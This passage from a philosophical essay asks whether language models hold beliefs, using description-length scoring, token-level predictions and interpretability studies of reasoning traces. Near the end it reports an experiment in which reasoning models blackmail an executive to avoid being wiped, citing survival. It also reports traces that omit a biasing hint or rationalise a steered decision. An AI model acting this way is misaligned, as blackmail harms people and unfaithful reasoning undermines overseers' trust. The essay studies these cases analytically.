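Finzi and colleagues account for computation by considering only programs that finish within a time limit, and choosing the one with the smallest expected two-part total. This also handles the pseudo-random noise in frame F better. If the generator is strong, an observer without its starting value can't find the short description in any reasonable time, so under a suitable time limit the frame counts as random, as Dennett presumably wanted.

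A strict limit has an odd effect, though. A calculation that finishes just in time is free, and one that takes a second longer is useless. A graded score avoids this by adding a third term:

$$S(M) = L(M) + L(D \mid M) + \lambda\, C(M).$$

$C(M)$ is the amount of computation needed to produce the model's predictions, and $\lambda$ is the number of extra bits someone would accept to save one unit of computation. The best model is the one with the lowest score.

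In an invented example, three interpreters predict a reasoning model's final answers to 1,000 four-option questions. Stating the answers without any predictions takes 2,000 bits. All three interpreters are given the questions, which don't count toward the description length. The first has the model's weights and runs the network several times on each question. The second works out the answers from a list of what the model believes about the subject. The third knows only how often the model picks each letter.

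| Description | Bits for the description | Bits for the answers | Units of computation | Score at $\lambda = 0.1$ | Score at $\lambda = 1$ | Score at $\lambda = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the network | 0 | 800 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,800 | 100,800 |
| List of beliefs | 300 | 900 | 10 | 1,201 | 1,210 | 2,200 |
| Letter frequencies | 10 | 1,900 | 0 | 1,910 | 1,910 | 1,910 |

Running the network is best when $\lambda$, the weight on computation, is below about 0.4. The list of beliefs is best between about 0.4 and 71. Above that, even working out what follows from the beliefs takes too much computation.

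The reasoning model is the same in every column, while the value of $\lambda$ depends on the interpreter's computers and deadlines. If having beliefs required the belief description to have the lowest score, a model could lose its beliefs because the interpreter got a faster computer, which is hard to accept.

An interpretationist can avoid this problem by using $\lambda$ only to choose which description to use. The list of beliefs takes 1,200 bits in total and the bare answers take 2,000, so the list describes a real pattern whatever the value of $\lambda$. This solution is harder for anyone who adopts Lederman and Mahowald's criteria for a good explanation, because they include tractability, which depends on who is doing the calculating.

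### Patterns we could do without

James Ladyman and Don Ross, in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), thought Dennett's test let in too much. They wanted a pattern to count as real only if a full account of the data needs it. Their definition, which McAllister quotes in full, has two conditions. First, the pattern has to be projectable, and as Suñé and Martínez explain, a rule that just pairs one input with one output doesn't qualify. Second, the pattern has to carry information about some data more economically than the bit map does, and there must be no simpler real pattern from which one could calculate those data. Ladyman and Ross measure economy by logical depth, the number of steps the shortest program takes to print a string, rather than by the length of that program, as Kolmogorov did.

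Suñé and Martínez restate the definition in terms of program length and find a counterexample. Their data is a random 600-megabyte string $A$ written twice. Another string, $Q$, consists of the first third of $A$ followed by 200 megabytes of irrelevant noise. $Q$ carries information about the data because it contains part of $A$. No string shorter than $Q$ can reproduce all the data, since that takes at least 600 megabytes. $Q$ therefore counts as a real pattern, even though half of it is noise.

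Their repair compares patterns directly. Write $K(D \mid P)$ for the length of the shortest program that prints the data $D$ when it has $P$ as an input. A pattern $Q$ is dispensable if there is another pattern $P$ such that

$$K(D \mid P, Q) = K(D \mid P) \quad \text{and} \quad K(P) < K(Q).$$

In other words, someone who has $P$ gains nothing by adding $Q$, and $P$ is simpler. The first third of $A$ on its own makes $Q$ dispensable. On this account, a pattern is real if it carries information about at least one set of data and isn't dispensable for that set.

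Under the repaired definition, a model's weights don't make its beliefs dispensable. Someone with the weights and unlimited time would gain nothing from a list of the beliefs, so the equation holds. But the weights are far more complex than the list, so the inequality fails. A simpler description with all the same information could make the beliefs dispensable. An example would be a few statistical rules about wording that predicted everything the beliefs predict.

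McAllister objects that Ladyman and Ross allow only one real pattern per data set, without giving any reason to think that only one corresponds to anything in the world. The objection is fair for patterns that encode an entire data set, but many patterns encode only part of one. Suñé and Martínez give the example of stretches of DNA in which the letter C is followed by G unusually often. Geneticists study these stretches, although knowing where they are is far from enough to reconstruct a genome. In the 600-megabyte example, both $A$ and its first third pass the repaired test. A belief about Lu's job is also a partial pattern, since it helps predict some of what a model writes and is irrelevant to the rest.

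### The length of the key

Dennett left the key that links chess moves to streams of gliders out of his calculations. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse judges interpretations by the length of such a key. *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (Millhouse 2019) asks when a physical system really carries out a particular computation. An interpretation of the system consists of two mappings, one from the system's physical states to the states of an abstract machine, and one from the machine's inputs to things that someone could do to the system. If a different input would have changed what the machine does, the corresponding intervention must change what the system does. Millhouse ranks rival interpretations by their Kolmogorov complexity, so the best is the one that the shortest program can compute.

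Without a limit of this kind, a cooling stone would count as playing chess. Someone could measure its temperature every minute and write a table that pairs each reading with the next move of a famous game. But the moves come entirely from the table, which has to be as long as the game. The table also fails the condition about inputs, because nothing one could do to the stone would make it reply sensibly to a different move.

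Millhouse's *Really Real Patterns* (2021) later extended the idea from computations to patterns in general. According to Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?*, a mapping tends to be simple when the physical states it treats as the same are similar to each other and different from the rest. A research brief from the Santa Fe Institute gives Millhouse's example of a faulty mapping. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner to warn neuroscientists against reading too much into their data, and found a signal that correlated with taking another person's perspective.

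The key for a reasoning trace seems to be short: if the text argues for B, then the model believes B. A program would need a lot of code to understand English and apply this rule, but the same code would work for every trace. However, a short key is useful only if the pattern it picks out is projectable. "The model believed all along whatever it finally answered" takes one line and never fails because nobody can apply it until the answer has appeared, which also makes it useless.

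At token 400 of the invented trace, reading the belief off the text gives B, and taking the most common forced answer gives C. Both keys are short, so Millhouse's criterion doesn't rule out either.

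## Belief at the level of a single token prediction

An interpreter could also consider only one prediction at a time. At token 400, for example, the network computes a single set of probabilities, and on this view any belief the model has at that moment must show up in that prediction.

The argument for assigning beliefs to single token predictions has three premises: a forward pass is the only step the network computes as a whole, training scores each prediction, and anything longer, such as a 3,000-token trace, consists only of these steps. So if the model has beliefs, they belong to single passes, and saying that it believed B throughout a trace is at best a summary.

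The premise about the forward pass is hard to fault. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) likewise locates a model's learned strategies in the billions of computations it performs for every word. The premise about training is only partly true of reasoning models. In the first phase, the model is trained on existing documents, and its penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. But in a later phase, DeepSeek gave R1-Zero one score for each whole output. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, adds that a training objective constrains a system without describing it, much as "just gravity acting on water" is true of a river but doesn't explain the landscape the river carves.

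The last premise is true but proves little. A glider in the Game of Life consists entirely of cell updates, yet it moves across a grid of fixed cells. Beliefs might likewise belong to the longer pattern of token predictions rather than to any single one.

### What the belief would be about

Suppose the context ends with "The country directly south of Rwanda is" and the model gives "Burundi" a probability of 0.9. An interpreter could say the model believes that the next word is "Burundi", or that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The interpreter could also say the belief is about the hidden process that produces the text, for example that the text comes from a geography textbook and not a joke.

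Attributing a belief about the next word to the model adds almost nothing beyond restating one of its probabilities, just as attributing a "desire" to reach the ground to an apple restates that it falls. It is also unclear what would make such a belief correct. In the first phase of training, the next word comes from a real document, so 0.9 is a forecast that can be good or bad. When the model writes its own text, there is no next word until the sampling program picks one using the network's probabilities. If a user lowered the temperature, "Burundi" would appear more than 90% of the time, and that alone would make a 90% belief about the next word badly calibrated.

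### One answer in several wordings

A belief about Rwanda's neighbours is more interesting, but the probabilities for one token are a poor guide to it. In this invented example, a user asks which country is directly south of Rwanda. The last two columns split each first token's probability by the country that the full reply names.

| First token of the reply | Probability | Reply names Burundi | Reply names Tanzania |
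|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Burundi | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| The | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| It | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| South | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The most likely first token is "Tanzania", so greedy decoding would choose it. But 60% of sampled replies name Burundi. Those replies open in four different ways, and none of the four first tokens is as likely as "Tanzania". If the user had asked for a full sentence, "The" might have had a probability of 0.95, and the first prediction would have revealed almost nothing about which country the model would name. The first-token probabilities depend on both the answer the model would give and how it would phrase it.

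Adding up the probabilities of the different wordings fixes this, but it takes more than a single prediction. The 0.18 in the table is 0.20, the probability that the reply starts with "The", times 0.9, the probability that a reply starting with "The" goes on to name Burundi. Calculating the 0.9 requires running the model again on longer contexts.

The interpreter can instead restrict the wording, by asking for a letter from a list or supplying a sentence with only the country missing. This helps a good deal, but it also introduces a new context that the interpreter chose, and a model may favour some letters regardless of the question.

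### Shanahan's caution

Restricting the wording doesn't remove a more basic doubt. Shanahan (2022) argued in *Talking About Large Language Models* that when we give a network the start of a sentence, we are really asking which words are likely to follow. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come next isn't the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The likely word after "Twinkle, twinkle" is "little", and there is no corresponding fact to know. The likely continuation of a sentence about Frodo Baggins returning home is "the Shire", which doesn't exist.

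This seems right for a single prediction. A probability of 0.9 looks the same whether the model is completing a fact, a fiction or a nursery rhyme. We could find out whether the model treats them differently by asking it whether one can visit the Shire, but then we would be looking at its predictions in another context.

Shanahan also thought that to have beliefs about the world, a system must be able to update them on evidence from the world, which the network alone can't do. An encyclopedia contains knowledge too, but it doesn't literally know anything.

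Some readers took this to mean that language models are only next-token predictors and could never have beliefs. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejected that reading and said the claim was about when the word "belief" is appropriate. The "bare-bones" model is a function from text to probabilities. It is passive, and belief is tied to behaviour. Once a program repeatedly samples from the model and takes turns with a user, the whole system acts, and talk of belief becomes more natural. It becomes more natural still if the system can see images, use tools or control a robot. But Shanahan wouldn't use the word in its full sense for a simple chatbot, however good its conversation, because it can't go and check, for example, whether a pot is full of water.

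That last requirement goes beyond interpretationism as defined here, though a supplemented version could include it. The point about passivity matters more for this grain. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) also moves from the network to the system around it. It accepts "next-token predictor" as a description of the mechanism, but points out that in a loop with tools, the predictions can implement a policy for choosing actions.

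In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, a reply to Shanahan's original paper, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) ask why someone who calls a model just a next-token predictor doesn't go further and call it just a number cruncher. Presumably the reason is that training shaped the arithmetic to predict tokens. But later training shapes the model to answer questions and give advice, so by the same reasoning it does those things too. They compare this with Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers redesigned it for play. They say WD-40 is still a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers never changed the basic formula for that use.

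Their other argument is that next-token prediction can't explain the differences between models. If one model is good at answering questions about baseball and another at answering questions about baking, "it predicts the next token" is true of both, so it can't explain why only one of them can tell you how to whisk an egg. The models' training data could explain the difference, but that explanation already says more than that they "just" predict the next token. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a related objection, that at the level where a model is only a predictor, people are only predictors of their next sensations.

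These replies are good objections to the word "just". They give little support for attributing belief at the level of a single token, because answering a question or giving advice usually takes a whole response. They also conflict less with Shanahan's later position than with the sentences they were answering.

### Too little to interpret

When we take the intentional stance, we predict actions from beliefs and desires together. Suppose a user has said that the answer is C, and the model then gives C a probability of 0.7. The model may believe the answer is C and want to be correct, or it may believe the answer is B and want to please the user. Both interpretations fit the same probabilities. With a person, we could decide between them by watching what else the person did, but a single token prediction includes no other behavior. It doesn't help to say that the model only wants to predict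 the next token, because that desire would fit any probabilities.

Means-end reasoning is similarly hard to attribute to a single prediction. To choose something as a means is to choose it for the sake of something later, and the prediction has no later part. Strictly speaking, the sampling program chooses the token, not the network.

Anyone with the weights can calculate the exact probabilities of the next token, so prediction may work better here than anywhere else. This success is no evidence of belief, because the calculation is a design-stance prediction, which never assumes that the model is rational. It would be just as accurate for a network with random weights that printed gibberish.

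An intentional prediction, such as that the model will print "Burundi" because it believes Burundi is south of Rwanda, works well when a sentence is missing only its last word. It is much less useful for predicting whether a reply will start with "The" or "It".

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The discussion so far treats a forward pass only as a source of probabilities, but the computation inside the network can involve much more than the next word.

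In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They approximated part of the network with 30 million "features", units that often respond to a recognisable concept. When the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", features for Texas were active. Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The model had apparently worked out the state within a single pass, without writing it down.

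The researchers also gave the model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise and find a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the earlier words as well as the last one, so that the line led up to "habit". Steering the model towards "green" changed the ending only if they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the word they had injected 70% of the time.

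Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Later work suggests this kind of planning depends heavily on the model and the task.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require a plan to cause both a later word and earlier words that suit it. They found both effects in a 14-billion-parameter model from the Qwen-3 family. Asked to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", the model produced "an" partly because features for "accountant" were active, and suppressing those features made "an" less likely. In couplets, though, the Qwen models often identified a rhyme early but seldom planned far ahead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B,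 completed the same carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" and showed no evidence of planning.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) altered the activations at the end of the first line in 23 open models, which changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. They drew the much broader conclusion that such planning is universal. But in most models the intervention worked well only on the first line's last word, and may simply have changed what the second line had to rhyme with.

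*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) somewhat supports this less exciting explanation. In the largest models of three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Yet replacing those activations redirected the rhyme substantially only in Gemma-3-27B, where it succeeded up to 63% of the time. The other models kept relying on the last word of the first line. In ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

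Even in the best case, a single prediction doesn't give an interpreter enough evidence. The pass at the line break produces probabilities for the first word of the next line, which was "His", and nothing about that word suggests a rabbit. The researchers could call the activity a plan because they looked inside the network and then watched what happened several tokens later.

### Two belief states with the same prediction

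The remaining suggestion was that the belief is about the process that generates the text. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested a precise version of it. They trained small networks on text from hidden Markov models, simple machines that print a token each time they move between hidden states. A reader who knows how the machine works can keep a running probability for each state. Shai and colleagues call this set of probabilities a belief state. If $\eta$ is the current belief state, written as a row of numbers, then after token $x$ it becomes

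$$\eta' = \frac{\eta T^{(x)}}{\eta T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where each entry of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the machine moves from one given state to another while printing $x$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One of their examples is a machine that prints 0, then 1, then either digit at random with equal probability, and repeats. Suppose a reader doesn't know where the machine is in its cycle. After seeing "01", the reader knows that the random digit is next and that a 0 will follow it. After seeing "10", the reader knows that the machine is equally likely to print the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 next. The next digit is again 50/50, but the one after it has only a 25% chance of being 0. The two belief states therefore give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the token after that.

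Shai and colleagues found that networks keep such states apart. In a more complicated process with many ties of this kind, distances between the network's internal representations closely matched distances between the belief states ($R^2$ = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but fit next-token predictions much less well ($R^2$ = 0.31). Their explanation is that a difference that doesn't matter for this token may matter for a later one, so a network that discarded it would eventually predict worse. This answers part of the argument from training, because scoring predictions one at a time can still reward information about the whole future.

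These networks were tiny, with vocabularies of two or three tokens, and the experiment didn't show how they used the information. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open general-purpose models long sequences from 40 such processes and could read the belief states from the activations with a fit of 0.83 to 0.99. When they substituted a different belief state, the next-token predictions shifted to match it. It remains unresolved whether the information beyond what the next token needs affects later predictions.

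Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary language. One model wrote the text while a hidden setting with eight possible values nudged its choice of words, and a small network was then trained on it. A probe of that network identified the current setting 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer and 12.5% for random guessing. The probe's fit with the ideal observer's probabilities was 0.49. A network whose training text jumped between settings in no particular order reached 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the fit came from recognising the settings rather than learning how one led to another.

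"Belief state" is a technical term in this work, and finding one doesn't settle whether the network has beliefs. Infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same text, so good prediction alone doesn't determine which process the supposed belief is about. But the example of "01" and "10" is a problem for anyone who combines interpretationism with the smallest grain. An ideal predictor gives the same 50/50 probabilities in both cases, so its behaviour at this grain is identical and, on this view, its beliefs must be too. A representationalist can say that the beliefs differ because the internal states do. An interpretationist can agree only if the behaviour to be interpreted includes at least one more token.

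## Belief over a whole reasoning trace

A reasoning trace gives an interpreter thousands more tokens to work with and lets them compare earlier parts with later ones. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) goes through one trace sentence by sentence. In it, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a smaller relative of DeepSeek's R1, works out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The number has five base-16 digits, each corresponding to four binary digits, so the trace starts off towards 20. At sentence 12 the model decides to check this, and at sentence 13 it begins converting the number to decimal. It gets 419,430, which takes 19 binary digits. It then notes the conflict with 20, repeats its calculations, and at sentence 66 explains the discrepancy. The first 6 is 0110 when written with four binary digits, but the leading zero doesn't count.

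In terms of belief, the model thought the answer was 20, had doubts, worked out that it was 19, and found its mistake. This describes one believer whose view develops. We would expect a believer who has got both 20 and 19 to look for the error, and the model spends about twenty sentences doing so. Bogdan and colleagues blocked later tokens from drawing on sentence 12, the decision to check. The effects stood out at sentence 43, where the model notices the conflict, and at sentence 66, where it resolves it.

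### Supposing, asserting and believing

Even if a model has beliefs, it needn't believe every sentence in its trace. Someone proving that there is no largest prime starts by supposing that there is one. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, lists supposition as a separate attitude from belief and from credence, which is a degree of belief. He also distinguishes a standing belief, which a person has even when asleep, from a judgment, which is active at a particular time. In a network, the weights would encode standing beliefs and the activations would encode judgments. A view that changes partway through a trace has to be more like a judgment, since the weights stay the same.

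The later steps of a trace usually show whether a sentence was a supposition. If the model writes "say it's B", derives a contradiction and moves on, it was only supposing B. If it keeps relying on B and then answers B, belief is the better description. A single token prediction doesn't include these later steps, so we can first draw the distinction at the grain of the trace.

Asserting something is different again, because it involves vouching for it to somebody. That is why "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, although it could be true. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed this out in 1942. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on such sentences. With reasoning switched on, the models accepted the sentence 53 percentage points more often on average when the speaker was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, and so wasn't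 asserting it. The same change raised acceptance of an ordinary sentence by only 6 points. The traces suggest that the models were mostly applying a remembered rule about Moore's paradox, so this is weak evidence about what they do when they make statements themselves.

It isn't clear that a model asserts anything in its trace. Often no user will see the trace, and DeepSeek scored R1-Zero's outputs only on the final answer and the format. "It must be B" informs a user when it appears in an answer, but in a trace it may just be text that makes a correct answer more likely. Chalmers calls traces "pre-interpreted" because they already consist of sentences, but warns that they are often inaccurate about the process that produces them and leave much of it out. An interpretationist should therefore treat the text as behaviour that needs interpreting rather than a transcript of the model's beliefs.

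### *Reasoning Theater*

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured how far a trace's text lags behind the answer the model is going to give. They tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion weights) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion), on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps.

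At many points along each trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer, whether or not it was correct, in three ways. They probed the model's activations up to that point, forced the model to answer at that point, and had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far. They told Gemini to look for signs that the text favoured an option, without solving the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if it found none.

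On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, while the reader model caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call a trace performative when the model has in effect settled on an answer but goes on writing as if it hadn't. To measure this, they compared how fast the accuracy of two predictors rose:

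$$\text{performativity rate} = \text{average of } \left|\Delta\,\text{probe} - \Delta\,\text{reader}\right|,$$

where each $\Delta$ is the slope of a smoothed accuracy curve, and the average is over steps of 5% of the trace. They also calculated it with forced answers in place of the probe.

| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
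| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For R1, the contrast between easy and hard questions is very large. It is much smaller for GPT-OSS, but the probe also predicted that model's answers on GPQA-Diamond poorly, with an average accuracy of about 51%.

The rate compares slopes, so it can miss a constant gap between the probe and the reader. If the probe were 30 points ahead throughout, the rate would be zero, no matter how performative the traces were. The accuracy curves would show that gap, so they are better evidence than the rate alone.

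The difference between the traces and the probe is also milder than the word "theater" suggests. Asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. The probe gave B more than 90% from the beginning. The text expresses no settled belief, rather than belief in another answer, when the model's answer was already highly predictable. Boppana and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers encourages a model to stay relevant and mostly accurate, but not to be brief or to state its conclusion early.

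If the rest of a trace makes no difference to the answer, one can skip it. Boppana and colleagues stopped the trace once the probe was confident enough, which saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy. The savings depend on the confidence threshold. With R1 on MMLU-Redux, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy.

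They expected that "wait" and similar turns might be part of the performance too, but the evidence is mixed. In 215 of R1's 522 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Those traces had 0.020 reconsiderations, realisations and backtracks per step, against 0.045 in the others. So expressions of doubt do tend to appear in traces where the answer is uncertain, but their timing didn't reliably match changes in the probe. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a sharp shift in the probe as at other times. This didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS the doubts seemed to come before the shifts. The results also varied with the window size and threshold used. An interpreter who correctly says that a model changed its mind during a trace may therefore be wrong that the change happened at the word "wait".

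### Why one token's activations weren't enough

An attention probe predicted R1's final answers on MMLU-Redux with 87.98% accuracy. This kind of probe combines the activations at every token so far and learns how much weight to give each one. An ordinary linear probe, which reads one token's activations at a time, reached only 31.85%. An attention probe trained on random labels got 28.24%, about what guessing would give, so the probe's extra flexibility alone doesn't explain the good result.

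Boppana and colleagues conclude that information about the network's answer is available at particular places in the sequence, not at every token. A probe has to find those places.

The failed probe supports the larger grain less than it seems to. A forward pass can also draw on the activations at all the earlier tokens. A forced answer relies on this, and Boppana and colleagues took theirs from the probabilities for a single letter. So the pass that produces the letter has the answer available, even though a linear probe couldn't find it at an arbitrary token. The probe's failure is evidence about where the network stores information, but it doesn't show which stretch of behaviour to interpret, which is what an interpretationist needs to know.

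### Later tests of early answers

Several groups have since looked for the point where the answer settles. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence in traces from three Qwen3 models. In the smallest, with 4 billion weights, the answer changed in only 32% of cases, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. Traces on multiple-choice and numerical questions also had about three flips each, in which the forced answer changed and then changed back within a few sentences. Datta and colleagues smoothed these out by counting a new answer only once it had lasted for several sentences. In Dennett's terms, they treated the flips as noise around a simpler pattern. That seems reasonable, since recording the position of every flip adds bits to the description and does little to predict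 the final answer.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a Gemma 4 model, excluding questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning. Confidence in the answer usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. Its position depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the questions, coming after 13–23% of the trace for Gemma and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. Many traces had points before the boundary where the model, if stopped, would have given a different answer with high confidence. These earlier answers are good candidates for beliefs that the model held and gave up.

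After the boundary, the models often kept expressing doubts and rechecking without any effect on the answer. When Scalena and colleagues altered 20% of the numbers in that part of gpt-oss-20b's traces, the answer stayed the same 95% of the time, compared with 61% when they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary. But altering half the numbers after the boundary changed 28% of answers, so the later text still has some effect on the answer.

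Models don't always settle on an answer early. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that when two small Qwen 2.5 models eventually got a school mathematics problem right, they could give the correct answer after the first step less than 5% of the time.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, question whether probes detect the option a model will choose or just the one it is about to mention. A trace that weighs several options has to name them, and just before a name appears, the activations must contain whatever produces it. They trained a separate probe for each on an artificial puzzle, at points just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong option. The probe for the option about to appear was right 97% of the time, while the probe for the final answer was right 22% of the time, barely above chance. In an exploratory test, they swapped in activations from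 just before a different option. This made the model name that option next in 70% of cases but hardly ever changed its final answer, so whatever makes a model mention an option is clearly not the same as believing it.

Han and colleagues failed to reproduce the early answers with another small relative of R1, though their probe was given only 64 tokens at a time. When they gave a probe the whole text so far, as Boppana and colleagues had, it predicted Qwen3-8B's final answers on MMLU well, even before the trace had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 12%, so it wasn't simply working out the correct answers. The original finding therefore holds in at least one other model on similar questions, but it may not hold for every task.

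### Running the trace again from a chosen sentence

A forced answer doesn't always show where the trace is heading. When Bogdan and colleagues forced answers around sentence 13 of the binary-digits trace, they saw no sign that anything important had happened. The model had just chosen a better method but hadn't yet done the calculation that would give 19. But when they let the model continue from there 100 times, the proportion of correct answers rose sharply.

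They turned this into a measure of how much a sentence matters. For each sentence $S$, they compared continuations that contained it with continuations in which the model had written something different in meaning:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ replaced}) \,\big\|\, p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ kept})\,\big].$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. It is the average number of extra bits needed to encode answers from the first set with a code designed for the second. Suppose that 70% of continuations end in C and 30% in B when the sentence is replaced, and that 50% end in each when it is kept. The sentence's importance is then $0.7\log_2\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.3\log_2\frac{0.3}{0.5}$, or about 0.12 bits.

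Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten hard mathematics problems. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty mattered most. Forced answers had instead picked out the sentences that carried out calculations, and much of that calculation was bound to happen once the plan was in place.

In a follow-up, *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used resampling to test whether the reasons in a trace drive what the model does. They gave a fictional scenario to four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a 235-billion-weight Qwen3. In the scenario, an AI assistant is about to be wiped and can blackmail the executive responsible. Some traces contained sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". An interpreter would naturally take such a sentence to express a desire that explains the blackmail.

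A model may express an idea again after it is removed, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea stopped reappearing. For sentences about self-preservation, this took only one to four attempts, and removing them changed the outcome by a negligible 0.001–0.003 on the divergence measure. Removing plans for the blackmail had a larger effect. The self-preservation results don't prove that the models had no desire to survive, because a desire can influence someone who never mentions it. But if that desire had accounted for much of their behavior, one might have expected sentences about it to keep reappearing.

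Macar and colleagues also studied the reverse case, in which something influences the answer but the text never mentions it. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B answered questions that came with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured B. They chose 40 traces that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, kept the first part of each trace, and let the model continue. The more of the trace they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was mostly gradual. So the hint had biased many small steps, and the resulting text could pass on the bias without the hint. They call this "nudged reasoning". It isn't theatre, because the text does help produce the answer, but the text is an incomplete statement of the model's reasons because it omits the hint.

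*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports something closer to rationalisation. Before a model had written any reasoning, a probe could often predict whether it would call a software tool. Altering the activations along the direction the probe had found reversed the decision in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. In the reasoning that followed, the model often justified the new decision instead of resisting it.

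### When the words and the answer point to different beliefs

This complicates the simplest way of reading a trace, because the belief that the text expresses can differ from the belief that best predicts the answer. If belief is whatever makes behaviour predictable, the model seems to have both.

An interpretationist can reply that neither is the right test, because the belief has to fit all the behaviour together. We interpret people this way too, looking for beliefs and desires that explain what they say along with everything else they do. When a barrister argues for an hour that the defendant was at home, we don't conclude that the barrister believes it. For R1 and the "New World Order" question, the obvious interpretation, which fits both the trace and the answer, is that the model believed B from the start and wrote out the options because training had made long traces a habit.

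The invented case from the beginning is harder. The text argued for B until token 1,900 and then switched to C, but 70% of the forced answers at token 400 were already C.

Suppose all 50 sentences between tokens 400 and 1,900 support B. Three interpreters each assign probabilities to those sentences, to the final answer and to ten forced answers, seven of which are C and three B. The first says the model believes B, and gives each sentence a 95% chance of supporting B and each answer a 10% chance of being C. The second says the model believes C and is reporting its view, and puts those chances at 30% and 90%. The third says the model leans towards C but is trying out the case for B, and puts them at 95% and 70%.

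| Interpretation at token 400 | Bits for the sentences | Bits for the final answer | Bits for ten forced answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes B | 3.7 | 3.3 | 23.7 | 30.7 |
| Believes C and reports its view | 86.8 | 0.2 | 11.0 | 98.0 |
| Leans towards C and tries out B | 3.7 | 0.5 | 8.8 | 13.0 |

The second interpretation fails badly, although it predicts the final answer best. The interpretationist is right that fitting the answer alone isn't enough.

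Which of the other two interpretations is better depends on what counts as behaviour. If we count only the sentences in the trace and the final answer, the third interpretation saves just 2.8 bits. It also takes longer to state, because it adds that the model was arguing for B as an exercise without saying so, and a few extra words would use up the saving. On that evidence, the plain reading, that the model believed B and changed its mind, is at least as good. If we also count the forced answers, the third interpretation saves nearly 18 bits and looks much better.

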